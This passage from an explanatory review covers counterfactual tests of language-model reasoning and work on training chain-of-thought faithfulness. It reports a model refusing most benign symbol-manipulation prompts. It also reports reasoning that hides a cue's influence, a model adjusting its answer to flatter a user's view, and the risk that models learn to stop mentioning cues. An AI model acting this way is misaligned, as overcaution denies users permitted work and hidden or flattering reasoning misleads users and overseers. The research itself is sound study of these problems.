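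The form of the question can also add difficulty. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests described as counterfactual only change an input and ask for the new result. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's stricter sense, a counterfactual question asks how a particular case that has already occurred would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose a program has a visible input x and a hidden input r, and it returned −1 when x was 1. To say what it would have returned if x had been 3, a model must first infer r from that result. On such questions, strong models scored 25% to 40% lower than when they were told r. That drop reflects the extra inference step, so it isn't evidence that their answers to the simpler questions were lucky.

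#### Ambiguity and odd formats

Altering a problem can leave it with two defensible answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The altered version adds that Alex's recorded weight is 497. GPT-5.5 changed its total to 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. All three models detected the contradiction but resolved it differently, so marking either answer wrong would be weak evidence of how they solved the original. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by rewriting a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer.

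Unnatural inputs can cause failures that have nothing to do with mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents competition problems in distorted formats, such as text that runs back and forth or vertically. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

#### Wrong answers and new shortcuts

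Testers also need to confirm that the correct answer has changed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models altered 150 medical questions each, and only 25.3% of the 900 results were valid. More than half of the invalid ones left the correct answer unchanged. A test built from those questions would mark a model wrong for correctly keeping its answer. When the problem is a program, as in the work by Vashishtha and colleagues, running it gives the new answer.

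Finally, a set of altered problems can contain a shortcut of its own. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT models up to GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50%, which is chance, on a set of automatically generated counterfactual questions. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, scored 79.1%. Two language models fine-tuned on such questions reached 63.0% and 71.5%, but they may have learned the same patterns as the classifier.

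*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) reports a similar gain from training a small model on pairs of situations that differ in one condition that changes the correct action. The trained model got both sides of new pairs right 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline. The paper cautions that the model might have learned typical patterns of decisions without using the stated rule. It proposes a test that keeps the situation fixed and changes only the rule, but this test has not yet been run.

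### Training explanations to predict behaviour

Counterfactual inputs can also test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer. Suppose the prompt includes the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model answers B. If B is correct but the model would have answered A without that sentence, the answer is lucky. The written reasoning may not mention the professor.

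Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to disclose such influences:

1. The model answers a two-option question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
3. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
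4. If the reasoning isn't faithful, the model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts.
5. Training makes faithful reasoning more probable and unfaithful reasoning less probable.

The simulator can also be right by luck, because there are only two options and most cues don't change the answer. Hase and Potts therefore compare it with a simulator that is given the answer but not the reasoning. They also separately measure how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it flags one that didn't.

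On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate for gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting helped much less, even when the prompt described the test. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step took more than ten hours to match two hours of the full method.

The training didn't produce a general ability to explain answers. When the altered input was a different but related question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on some datasets it rose because the answers became more predictable, not because the explanations improved. Training also helped little with cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, a score that combines detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against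 one.

The trained model may also keep following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and didn't mention her opinion. Afterwards, it wrote in its reasoning that most people would call this wrong and that it would adjust its response to match her view, then gave the same answer as before. The method reveals this kind of luck but doesn't remove it. A developer could then withhold the reward from answers that depend on a cue, but Hase and Potts didn't combine their method with training for correct answers. Such a penalty might also lead a model to stop mentioning the cue.

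### The three tests compared

How much work a counterfactual test takes depends mostly on who alters the inputs. Renaming trains with a program takes almost no work. For MemoReason, a language model drafted the questions and rules, but human annotators had to correct almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about two hours per document.

| | Paraphrases | Consistency checks | Counterfactual inputs |
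| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects | Guesses, and shortcuts that depend on the wording | Unstable answers and contradictions | Guesses, and the shortcut that the tester suspected |
| Misses | Shortcuts that survive rewording, such as the name rule | Shortcuts and errors that are stable and coherent | Shortcuts that nobody suspected |
| Can wrongly flag | Competent answers, if a rewording changes the meaning or adds work | A valid method that often slips | Competent answers, if the altered problem is harder or ambiguous |
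| Needs | A known answer and checked rewordings | Several outputs, but no known answer | A suspected shortcut, an altered input and its new correct answer |
| Costs | One more answer per rewording, and some checking | From a few to dozens of answers per question, and little human work | Hours of expert work, unless a program can alter the input and find the new answer |
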